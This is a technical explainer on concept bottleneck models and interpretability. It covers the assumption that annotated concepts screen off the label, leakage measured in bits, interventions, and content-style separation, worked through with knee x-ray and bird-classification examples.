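# Conditional-Independence Assumptions in Concept-Based Interpretability

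## Concept-based explanations and conditional independence

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of explainable machine learning that explains a classifier's output using properties people have names for. For example, a knee x-ray gets a high arthritis grade because it shows a bone spur and a narrowed joint, or a photograph gets the label "crow" because the bird has black wings. Some methods build these properties into a neural network from the start, while others look for them in a network that is already trained.

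These explanations rely on assumptions about statistical independence. An explanation based on bone spurs and joint width is complete only if the x-ray contains no other information about the grade. It is accurate only if the network's "bone spur" value depends on bone spurs and not on, say, the make of the x-ray machine. Many models also assume that the concepts are independent of one another given the image.

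### Pixels and concepts

Feature-attribution methods, such as LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, explain a prediction in terms of the input. For an image, they score how much each pixel or region contributed to the output, and the result is usually a heat map that applies only to that image. A heat map of a knee can show that the joint mattered, but not which aspect of the joint, since a spur, a patch of calcification and a narrow gap can all lie within the same small area.

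*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that humans can understand, that many data samples share, and that are directly relevant to the task. Wing colour fits this definition, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. Because many images share a concept, an explanation can generalise from one knee with bone spurs to others.

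X is the input, Y the true label, and C the list of human-annotated concepts. Hats mark the model's versions, so Ĉ is the list of learned concepts and Ŷ is the predicted label. Lower-case letters are values for a single example.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard architecture comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), which revived an idea that researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009, before end-to-end neural networks overtook it in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts in series. The concept encoder g maps the input to one number per concept, Ĉ = g(X), and the label predictor f maps only those numbers to the label, Ŷ = f(Ĉ). One can convert an ordinary network by resizing a layer to one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its annotated concept. Training requires examples with both concept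 annotations and labels, but at test time the model needs only the image.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two datasets. One contains 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), where the task is to predict a four-level severity grade from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs, joint space narrowing and calcification. Radiologists assess the same ten features when they assign the grade.

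The other, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), is a standard test bed for concept-based models. It holds 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the task is to name the species. The usual version has 112 binary concepts. Many of them fall into groups that each describe one property, such as wing colour. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that a property with several possible values becomes a series of yes-or-no concepts: red wings, brown wings and so on.

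The original CUB bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is annotated as having black wings, even one whose wings are behind a branch. The concepts are therefore class-level, and all training photographs of a species share one list of 112 values. This makes CUB's annotated concepts a function of the label, which matters when the dataset is used to test independence. The OAI concepts are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different annotations.

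The encoder can pass concepts to the label predictor in several forms. Suppose it gives a bone spur a probability of 0.62. A model with hard concepts rounds this and passes on 1. A model with soft concepts passes on 0.62 or its logit, the unbounded score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability (here about 0.49). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" only for models that combine binary concepts with separate training of the two parts. A hard binary concept can carry at most one bit, while a real-valued score can carry more, including information that the annotated concept lacks, which researchers call leakage.

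### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures. In each, L_C is the total error over all concepts, and L_Y is the error on the label.

The independent bottleneck fits the two parts separately, each on annotated data:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i),c_i),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i),y_i)$$

The label predictor learns from true concepts here, although at test time it has to work with the encoder's estimates. The sequential bottleneck removes that mismatch. It fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on the encoder's output:

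$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat c_i),y_i),\qquad\text{where } \hat c_i=\hat g(x_i)$$

The joint bottleneck fits both parts at once, with a weight λ > 0 on the concept error:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i \left[\lambda L_C(\hat c_i,c_i)+L_Y(f(\hat c_i),y_i)\right],\qquad\text{where } \hat c_i=g(x_i)$$

As λ approaches 0, the concepts lose their influence on training and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, the procedure approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, errors in predicting the label can change the learned concepts. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, the values with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. Results can depend heavily on this choice, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* acknowledges about its own experiments.

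| Model | X-ray grade, root mean square error (0–3 scale) | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where the sequential and joint models even beat the standard network. It did hurt performance on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the lost performance. Koh and colleagues attribute this recovery to joint training's ability to modify the concepts to suit the task. The concept error barely changed, so a low concept error is poor evidence that the learned concepts still match their names.

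### Interventions

The main attraction of the design is that a person can intervene on it, replacing a learned concept with a value they supply and recomputing the prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can set that concept to "absent" and see how this affects the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that interventions can also serve as hints, giving the model an expert's prior knowledge that would be hard to express by editing pixels.

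Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by copying in the annotated values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the sequential and joint label predictors had learned from logits, which have no natural value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set each corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present concept and the 5th for an absent one. They corrected related concepts together (all the wing colours at once) and only where the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. They call the bird results optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species is assumed to look alike.

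How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. The independent model did best when all ten x-ray concepts were replaced, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concepts, but it did slightly worse than the others when none were replaced. In a joint x-ray model with λ lowered to 0.01, supplying the correct concepts slightly increased the error because the learned concepts differed too much from the annotated ones for the substitution to make sense. On the bird data, feeding probabilities instead of logits to the joint model's label predictor made interventions work better but raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

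An intervention of this kind acts on the model, not on the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling would not cause arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction.

### Reading concepts out of an existing network

When a model can't be retrained with annotated concepts, post-hoc methods can search the finished network's activations for those concepts. They typically use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations. Concept activation vectors, the best-known version, represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations. When Koh and colleagues fitted probes to their standard networks, the probes predicted concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did, with an average error of 9% against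 3% on the birds and 0.68 against 0.53 on the x-rays. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model's prediction depends on it. That dependence is hard to test because it is unclear how to change one concept in the activations without changing the others.

### Screening off

These methods share an idea that is older than machine learning. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in a book published in 1956, after his death. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) retells, is a barometer. A storm often follows a drop in the mercury, and the two are correlated because both result from a fall in atmospheric pressure. The pressure screens the barometer off from the storm, meaning that someone who already knows the pressure has fallen learns nothing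 more about the storm by looking at the barometer. If the instrument is stuck, the chance of a storm is the same.

In the language of probability, A and E are independent given C when

$$P(A,E\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(E\mid C)$$

for all values of the three variables. Wherever the conditional probabilities exist, this is equivalent to P(E | A, C) = P(E | C): with C in hand, A makes no difference to E.

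The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's own example with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 on other nights. Given the state of the food, the two illnesses are independent. Overall, each actor is ill on 17% of nights, so if the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights. The actual figure is 7.3%, and the food accounts for the whole difference.

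Screening off typically arises in two causal arrangements. C may be a common cause, like the tainted food, or a link in a chain through which A brings about E. One cannot tell from the probabilities alone which arrangement holds, or in which direction a chain runs. One can therefore ask whether concepts screen off the label from the image whatever the causal order. For example, a bird's species determines its wing colour, which affects the photograph, whereas a radiologist starts from the x-ray, looks for bone spurs and then assigns a grade.

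### Measuring dependence in bits

Independence either holds or fails, and with real data one usually wants to know by how much it fails. Information theory supplies the measure. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, defines the entropy of a variable as the average information gained on learning its value:

$$H(Y)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit; a bird drawn evenly from 200 species has log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one has observed X. Mutual information is the difference, and conditional mutual information is the same difference for someone who already knows C:

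$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$
$$I(X;Y\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

In the theatre company, the leading lady's health on a given night has an entropy of about 0.66 bits. Learning about the leading man's health reduces this uncertainty by 0.058 bits on average, but it provides exactly 0 bits of further information to someone who already knows about the food.

*The Basic Inequalities*, a set of lecture slides on information theory, proves that conditional mutual information is never negative, and that it equals zero if and only if the two variables are independent given the third. So I(Y;X|C) = 0 is equivalent to Y being independent of X given C. Conditional mutual information also measures how far a concept set is from meeting this condition, which separates a set that leaves out 0.01 bits about the label from one that leaves out two bits.

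Conditioning can also create dependence. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, takes two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. The coins have no mutual information, but given the third variable, each coin determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit. Independence between two variables therefore does not guarantee independence given a third. The converse also fails, since the actors' illnesses were conditionally independent but still related overall.

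The data-processing inequality recurs throughout the subject: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. Since a concept encoder computes Ĉ from the image alone, the learned concepts cannot hold more information about the true label than the image does.

In a CBM, the predicted label Ŷ is independent of X given the predicted concepts Ĉ, because the label predictor has no other input. No architecture can guarantee the corresponding independence between the true label Y and X given the annotated concepts C, because it depends on the data and on who chose the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0 and identifies it as an implicit assumption behind most concept-based models.

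## When the concepts screen off the label

The assumption that the annotated concepts screen off the label, written Y ⊥ X | C, allows prediction in two steps. By the rules of probability alone,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c,x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every possible combination of concept values. If the concepts screen off the label, x drops out of the first factor:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

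The concept encoder estimates p(c|x), and the label predictor estimates p(y|c). Suppose the only concept is a bone spur, the encoder gives it a probability of 0.62, and severe arthritis affects 90% of knees with a spur and 20% of knees without one. The chance of severe arthritis is then 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 63%. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) defines a hard model's prediction this way, as an average over the possible concept values. A soft model instead feeds the number 0.62 to the label predictor, which gives the same answer only if the predictor's output changes linearly as its input goes from 0 to 1.

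The formula can also hold when the assumption fails. Suppose X and C are independent fair coin flips, and Y records whether they differ. Both sides of the formula equal one half, but once C is known, X determines Y, so the assumption fails. This can't happen when the image determines the concepts, because the sum then has only one non-zero term and the formula is equivalent to the assumption.

### An example with one concept and one other feature

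Half the knees in a clinic's files have a bone spur (C = 1), the only annotated concept. Some contain a surgical screw (S = 1), which is easy to see on the x-ray but not annotated. S equals C in 90% of the x-rays. Out of 1,000, 450 show both, 450 show neither, 50 show only a spur and 50 show only a screw. The label Y is whether the clinic refers the patient to a surgeon.

If the clinic refers exactly the patients with a spur, then Y = C and screening off holds. The screw predicts referral correctly 90% of the time, but it adds no information once we know whether the patient has a spur.

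Now suppose the clinic refers anyone with a spur or a screw, so Y = C or S. For patients with a spur the label is certain. Of the 500 patients without one, 50 have a screw, so a person who knows only C faces the uncertainty of a one-in-ten event, which is 0.469 bits. The x-ray removes that uncertainty. Averaged over all patients,

$$I(Y;X\mid C)=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.469)\approx 0.23\text{ bits}$$

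Predicting referral from the spur alone is wrong only for the 50 patients with a screw and no spur, so it is 95% accurate. That figure depends on the correlation between spurs and screws. If S becomes an independent fair bit, perhaps because the clinic starts taking patients from a sports-injury ward, each of the four combinations has 250 patients. Accuracy falls to 75% and the missing information rises to 0.5 bits, although the referral rule hasn't changed. If spurs and screws always occurred together, the spur would screen off the label perfectly, even though the rule also uses screws. Whether a concept set is complete therefore depends on the population as well as on how people assign the label.

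### Recognising animals from their attributes

The two-step formula comes from work on recognising objects without training examples. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to identify animals that were absent from the training photographs. A person can describe such an animal by attributes such as "furry", "black and white" and "eats bamboo". The dataset for this work, hosted by the Institute of Science and Technology Austria as *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), contains 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attribute values for each class. In lecture slides of the same title as the paper, Gao (2016) explains that the attributes belong to classes and not to individual images because adding a new animal should take little effort and only common knowledge.

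The main method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on the familiar animals. These classifiers estimate each attribute's probability for a new photograph, and the sum over attribute patterns turns the estimates into class probabilities. *Probabilistic AND-OR Attribute Grouping for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018), which extends the method, derives this kind of sum by treating image, attributes and class as a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

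With 85 binary attributes, the sum would have 2⁸⁵ terms, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Fixing the attributes of each class avoids this problem. If a^y is the attribute list of class y, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid a)=\frac{p(y)}{p(a^y)}\ \text{ if } a=a^y,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

so only one term remains for each class. Lampert and colleagues' method also takes all classes to be equally likely beforehand and multiplies the attribute probabilities together. It picks the class with the highest value of

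$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(a_m^y\mid x)}{p(a_m^y)}$$

where M is the number of attributes and the denominator is the frequency of that attribute value among the training classes. The multiplication requires a separate assumption, that the attributes are independent of one another, which *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) describes as generally incorrect.

According to Gao, direct attribute prediction was 40.5% accurate on the unseen animals, compared with 10% for chance and 65.9% for ordinary classification. Each animal in the dataset has a unique attribute list, so the correct list identifies the animal, and the photograph can't add any information about the label. Screening off therefore holds by construction, so missing attributes don't explain the gap. It comes from other sources, such as errors in predicting the attributes of unfamiliar animals.

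Lampert and colleagues' other method, indirect attribute prediction, first estimates which training animal a photograph resembles. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) gives the next step as

$$p(a_m\mid x)=\sum_k p(a_m\mid y_k)\,p(y_k\mid x)$$

where the y_k are the training classes. This looks like the earlier formula, but it assumes that the attributes are independent of the image given the class, C ⊥ X | Y. That is automatically true when each class has a fixed list. It does not imply Y ⊥ X | C, because if two animals had the same list, a photograph could still tell them apart.

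The bird benchmark works the same way. In its original annotations, one annotator per image recorded 312 attributes and a certainty score for each (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026). The class-level version replaces these with one list per species. If no two species share a list, then H(Y|C) = 0, so I(Y;X|C) = 0 whatever is in the photographs. A label predictor given the correct list could then name every species, so the independent bottleneck's mistakes on the birds would reflect errors in predicting concepts. We could learn little from good or bad results on these data about whether screening off holds elsewhere.

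### Names for the assumption

Havasi and colleagues call I(Y;X|C) = 0 the "Markovian assumption", since it makes x→c→y a Markov chain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) describe the concepts as a "sufficient statistic" for predicting the label. In statistics, this is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown quantity. The analogy is loose, because a statistic is computed from the data, while annotated concepts can contain information that the image lacks, such as the colour of a bird's hidden wings.

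Espinosa Zarlenga takes the term "complete description" of the label from a 2020 paper by Yeh and colleagues, who measure completeness by accuracy. Havasi and colleagues point out that a perfect score on this measure does not imply the Markovian assumption. For example, suppose a knee with a spur has a 90% chance of severe arthritis if some unannotated feature is present and a 70% chance if it is absent. The best guess is "severe" either way, so knowing the feature would not improve accuracy, but the image still contains information about the label that the concept lacks.

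Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the terms "conditional interpretability" and "Markov blanket" in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). They are interested in whether a user can check that a model reasons as the user would, and the assumption greatly reduces what the user has to check. A table of a model's outputs for every 10 × 10 black-and-white image would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows (about 10³⁰), while a table for every combination of ten binary concepts would have 1,024.

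Their definition, however, is weaker than the others because it requires I(Y;X_j|C) = 0 only for each input feature X_j separately. If the label indicates whether two random pixels differ, and the concepts are unrelated to either pixel, then each pixel alone is uninformative about the label, but the two together determine it. The definition would still count these concepts as sufficient. Replacing p(y|c,x) with p(y|c) requires the label to be independent of the whole image given the concepts.

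### Both causal orders

Makonnen and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models make no assumption about whether the concepts cause the label or the label causes the concepts. The x-ray task runs forwards, x→c→y, if the radiologist grades each knee from the concepts alone. The probabilities factorise as

$$p(x,c,y)=p(x)\,p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)$$

and dividing by p(x)p(c|x) gives p(y|x,c) = p(y|c).

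For birds the order runs the other way, y→c→x:

$$p(x,c,y)=p(y)\,p(c\mid y)\,p(x\mid c)$$

Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(y)\,p(c\mid y)\,p(x\mid c)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,p(c\mid y')\,p(x\mid c)}=\frac{p(y)\,p(c\mid y)}{p(c)}=p(y\mid c)$$

The factor p(x|c) appears in every term and cancels, so the image drops out here too.

The assumption is likely to fail differently in the two orders. In the forward order, it fails if the person assigning the label uses something outside the concept list, as the clinic does when it refers patients because of a screw. A correlated feature that the person ignores does not violate the assumption. In the reverse order, it can fail because of anything else in the image that the label influences. Species affects habitat as well as plumage, so the sea behind a gull is evidence about its species. Unless the plumage concepts already determine the species,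 the sea adds information, even if the person labelling the photograph ignores it.

### From screening off to a faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model's prediction in fact depends on. Suppose a model predicts a referral and gives "bone spur present" as its reason. The argument for accepting this as the model's reason, and as a full account of the evidence for referral, has three premises:

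1. The prediction passes only through the learned concepts Ĉ.
2. Ĉ means C, so that the value called "bone spur" tracks bone spurs and nothing else.
3. C screens off Y.

If the prediction depends only on the learned values, and those depend only on the named concepts, then the prediction depends only on the named concepts, which is enough for faithfulness. If the concepts also screen off the label, a model restricted in this way need not lose any accuracy, because once the concepts are known, the rest of the image can't improve the prediction.

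The architecture guarantees the first premise, since Ŷ = f(g(X)), but not that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The bottleneck can hold any function of the image, including one that detects screws. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) illustrates this gap with a diagram of the training setup. In the diagram, concepts and "nuisances" generate the image. Ordinary training requires only that each concept can be predicted from its learned representation, so a representation that also contains nuisances passes. The alternative in the diagram also requires predicting the representation from the concept, which penalises extra content. The narrower requirement that the representation ignore non-concept factors is called content-style separation.

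Adding a bottleneck to a network doesn't guarantee screening off either, because screening off is a property of the data, and the clinic will keep referring patients with screws whatever the network's architecture.

The clinic example separates these conditions. In each row below, the model predicts a referral exactly when its learned concept equals 1, so the first premise always holds.

| Clinic refers patients with | Encoder detects | Faithful? | Concept / label accuracy when S = C 90% of the time | Concept / label accuracy when S is independent |
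|---|---|---|---|---|
| a spur | a spur | yes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| a spur | a screw | no | 90% / 90% | 50% / 50% |
| a spur or a screw | a spur | yes | 100% / 95% | 100% / 75% |
| a spur or a screw | either one | no | 95% / 100% | 75% / 100% |

When the clinic refers patients for spurs but the encoder detects screws, the concepts screen off the label and the explanation is still wrong. The model reports a spur because it has found a screw. At a concept accuracy of 90%, the mistakes might look like ordinary error, and accuracy would be 100% if the validation set happened to contain only x-rays where the two features agree. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can achieve high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

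Interventions would not expose this model either. Replacing its "spur" value with the true one raises label accuracy from 90% to 100%, which looks like a success. Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information a learned concept carries about the label beyond what the annotated concept provides. This is also zero here because Y = C, so the annotated concept already determines the label. Comparing x-rays that have only a spur with x-rays that have only a screw would reveal the problem, if the dataset contains enough of them.

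The third row of the table shows the opposite combination. The spur detector is faithful because it gives the real reason for each prediction, but it misses every patient who has only a screw. A hard model with an incomplete concept set has the same problem. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose only concepts are fur and a tail, so it can't distinguish cats from dogs. Its explanations may be faithful even though its predictions are poor.

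### What a missing concept rewards

Incompleteness reduces accuracy, which is fairly harmless and easy to notice, but it can also cause training to change what the concepts mean. In the earlier example, the clinic refers patients with a spur or a screw. An encoder that detects only spurs makes no concept errors and leaves a label error of 5%. A second encoder, which reports "spur" whenever it sees either feature, has a concept error of 5% and no label error. If joint training simply counted errors, with concept errors weighted by λ, the first encoder would have a loss of 0.05 and the second 0.05λ. Training would therefore favor the second whenever λ is below 1, as it was in the joint bird model. Training the encoder on the concepts alone removes this incentive, because label errors then don't affect the encoder's training.

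Soft concepts can reveal the label with even less loss of concept accuracy. The encoder might output 0.1 when it detects neither feature, 0.2 when it detects only a screw and 0.9 when it detects a spur. Every value is correct after rounding, yet a flexible label predictor can use the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 to identify every referral.

Screening off limits how much a model can gain in this way. Because the encoder computes Ĉ from the image, the data-processing inequality gives

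$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)\le I(Y;X\mid C)$$

If the right-hand side is zero, no encoder can pass on label information that the annotated concepts lack. In the clinic it is 0.23 bits, so an encoder can pass on up to that much, and the one that detects either feature passes on all of it. Correcting that encoder's concept lowers label accuracy from 100% to 95%, because the correction removes the evidence of the screw. Similarly, the joint x-ray model with a small λ had slightly higher error when it received the correct concepts, though the experiment doesn't establish that missing concepts were the cause.

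When screws become independent of spurs in this clinic, the unfaithful encoder's label accuracy stays at 100% while the faithful model's falls to 75%, because screws do affect referrals. If the clinic instead refers patients only for spurs, relying on screws reduces accuracy to 50% after the same change. So the wrong explanation alone isn't enough to tell whether the model will fail in a new setting.

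Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal, because annotating every training example is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. In an experiment with only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck was 47.6% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unnamed activations. The two models predicted the 22 concepts about equally well. Even with all 22 corrected, the independent model was less accurate than the larger model was after several corrections. These results are good evidence that the named concepts were insufficient.

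Espinosa Zarlenga also infers incompleteness from the fact that models with automatically generated concepts tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. That inference is weaker because, as the animal data show, a model can be much less accurate than an ordinary classifier even when the correct concepts would identify every class.

Training can also favor the wrong feature when the concept set is complete. Suppose the clinic refers patients only for spurs, but spurs are faint on the x-ray, and an encoder that relies on the bone can identify them only 80% of the time. The screw is easy to see, and its presence or absence matches the spur's 90% of the time. An encoder trained only on correct spur annotations would therefore be more accurate if it detected the screw.

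## When the encoder responds only to the concepts

If an encoder predicts a bone spur because it detects a surgical screw, it violates the second premise of a faithful explanation, that Ĉ means C. Concept accuracy may not reveal this. A better test is to determine what the encoder would predict if a surgeon removed the screw without changing the bone. Defining this test precisely requires a model of what produces the x-ray's appearance.

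### A model of where images come from

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) starts from generative factors, the features of the world that determine what an image looks like. Some of them, G, correspond to concepts people can name, such as the size of a bone spur. The others, S, include the screw, the make of the x-ray machine and the exposure. G and S can be correlated because they may share causes. Old injuries, for instance, might lead to both spurs and screws, even though a surgeon can change one without changing the other. Together the factors produce the image X, and the encoder turns X into Ĉ.

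Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a label and let S affect the image but not the label:

$$p(g,s,x,y)=p(g,s)\,p(x\mid g,s)\,p(y\mid g)$$

In their example, the image shows a pair of digits, G, in some handwriting, S, and the label is the sum of the digits. Because G determines the sum, S gives no further information about the label once G is known. The clinic that refers patients for a spur or a screw doesn't fit this model, because its label also depends on S. For now, suppose annotators record G correctly, so C = G (confounded annotations are a separate problem).

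The encoder sees only the image, but averaging over all the images that the same factors could produce gives its behaviour as a function of the factors:

$$p(\hat c\mid g,s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid g,s)}\left[p(\hat c\mid x)\right]$$

The average removes the effect of anything in the image that the listed factors don't determine, such as random pixel noise. It also hides the effect of any factor missing from the list. If S contained only the screw, the average could hide an encoder's reliance on the make of the x-ray machine.

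### Content-style separation

An encoder satisfies content-style separation if

$$p(\hat C\mid G,S)=p(\hat C\mid G)$$

so that once the concept factors are fixed, changing anything else leaves the distribution of the learned concepts as it was. "Style" suits handwriting better than surgical screws, but the term covers every factor outside G.

The equation has to hold for all combinations of G and S, including those that never occur in the data. If spurs and screws always occur together, you can't tell from the data which of the two an encoder detects. Marconato and colleagues therefore define separation by intervention. They set G to some value g, let S vary as it does in the population, and record the distribution of Ĉ. Then they also set S to a particular value and measure how much the distribution changes. Their score is the largest change over values of S, averaged over values of G, and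 separation means that this score is zero.

In the clinic, spurs and screws each occur in half the patients. The distance here is the difference in average output. An encoder that detects either feature always outputs 1 when there is a spur, so forcing the screw to be present or absent has no effect. Without a spur, its average output is 0.5, and forcing the screw moves this to 1 or 0, a distance of 0.5. The score is the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. An encoder that detects only screws scores 0.5, and one that detects only spurs scores 0. These scores would stay the same if spurs and screws became more strongly correlated, but concept accuracy would change.

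Exact separation is a demanding standard. An encoder whose output doesn't depend on screws still fails if it misses faint spurs on underexposed x-rays, because exposure belongs to S and affects the output. Marconato and colleagues accept that approximate agreement is enough in practice, as it is between people who use the same word slightly differently, and that the tolerable level of disagreement depends on the application.

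### Disentanglement and alignment

Separation applies to the named concepts as a group, so an encoder that satisfies it will not respond to the screw but can still mix spurs with joint narrowing. Disentanglement rules out this mixing, which would leave neither output corresponding to anything a radiologist would recognise.

The word has two uses. Generative factors are disentangled if someone can change each without changing the others, even when common causes make them correlated, like spurs and screws. A learned representation is disentangled if each of its values responds to at most one factor. A pure screw detector meets the second definition, since it responds to exactly one factor, though the wrong kind. Marconato and colleagues therefore impose a stricter requirement, the first of two conditions that together make up what they call alignment:

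- D1: each learned concept has one matching factor in G, and as long as that factor stays fixed, forcing changes in any other factor (in G or S) leaves the learned concept unchanged. Every factor in G has at least one learned concept that matches it.
- D2: the average value of each learned concept always rises as its factor rises, or always falls.

D1 implies separation. D2 rules out values that depend on a single factor but in a way nobody could follow. The four encoders below differ in which conditions they meet. Spur size G₁ and joint narrowing G₂ each run from 0 to 3, and S is 1 if there is a screw.

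| Learned concepts | Separation | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ĉ₁ = G₁ + S, Ĉ₂ = G₂ | no | no | – |
| Ĉ₁ = G₁ + G₂, Ĉ₂ = G₁ − G₂ | yes | no | – |
| Ĉ₁ = G₁ with 0, 1, 2, 3 recoded as 2, 0, 3, 1; Ĉ₂ = G₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Ĉ₁ = 10G₁ + 5, Ĉ₂ = −G₂ | yes | yes | yes |

The encoders in the last three rows all preserve all the information about spur size and narrowing, so a flexible label predictor could do equally well with any of them. Mutual information can't distinguish them either, so only a person trying to read the values would notice the difference.

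Marconato and colleagues describe that person's task as a game of transferring names. The user has a knob for each factor and can watch the learned values. If turning the spur knob moves one value steadily up or down and leaves the rest unchanged, the user can label that value "spur". They deliberately made D2 strict, but they relax it for groups of related factors. For example, a model might store a position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, which people can still understand. A mixture of nose shape and sky colour would be much harder to understand.

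For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), alignment is a slightly too weak requirement, because the concepts already have names. An aligned encoder can reverse a concept's direction, as in the last row of the table, where Ĉ₂ falls as the joint narrows. It can also swap names, putting spur size under "narrowing" and narrowing under "spur". A user with the knobs would discover the swap, but a radiologist who only reads the names would be wrong about both concepts. So "Ĉ means C" requires alignment and also that each value has the right name and moves in the right direction.

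### Bounds on leakage

To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues test whether the learned concepts Ĉ can predict a label Y that now depends only on S, such as whether a knee contains a screw. Ĉ should be useless for this task, so any success counts as leakage.

There is an obvious objection. In the clinic where screws and spurs agree in 90% of patients, a perfect spur detector predicts the screw with 90% accuracy and carries 0.53 bits of information about it, through no fault of its own. To remove this effect, they set S by intervention, drawing it from a chosen distribution that is independent of G. (The measure I(Y;Ĉ|C) that Makonnen and colleagues use deals with the same problem by conditioning on the annotated concept.)

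Leakage, Λ, is then the gain in average log-likelihood of the best predictor that uses the learned concepts over the best one that ignores the image:

$$\Lambda=\max_q \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid x)]-\max_r \mathbb{E}[\log_2 r(y)]$$

$$\text{where } q(y\mid x)=\sum_{\hat c}p(\hat c\mid x)\,q(y\mid\hat c)$$

The best r is the true frequency of each label, so the second term equals −H(Y). The first term lies between two bounds. Marconato and colleagues derive both in the paper's preprint using Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

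For the lower limit, take the average over ĉ out of the logarithm, which can only reduce the value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid x)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid\hat c)]$$

The right-hand side is greatest when q(y|ĉ) is the true conditional probability, and it then equals −H(Y|Ĉ). Subtracting −H(Y) leaves I(Ĉ;Y).

For the upper limit, group the images by their value of s. Within a group the label no longer depends on the image, so one can move the average over images inside the logarithm, which can only increase the value:

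$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid x)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\log_2 \bar q(y\mid s)],\qquad \bar q(y\mid s)=\mathbb{E}[q(y\mid x)\mid s]$$

No prediction based on s can score higher than −H(Y|S). Together the two limits give

$$I(\hat C;Y)\ \le\ \Lambda\ \le\ I(S;Y)$$

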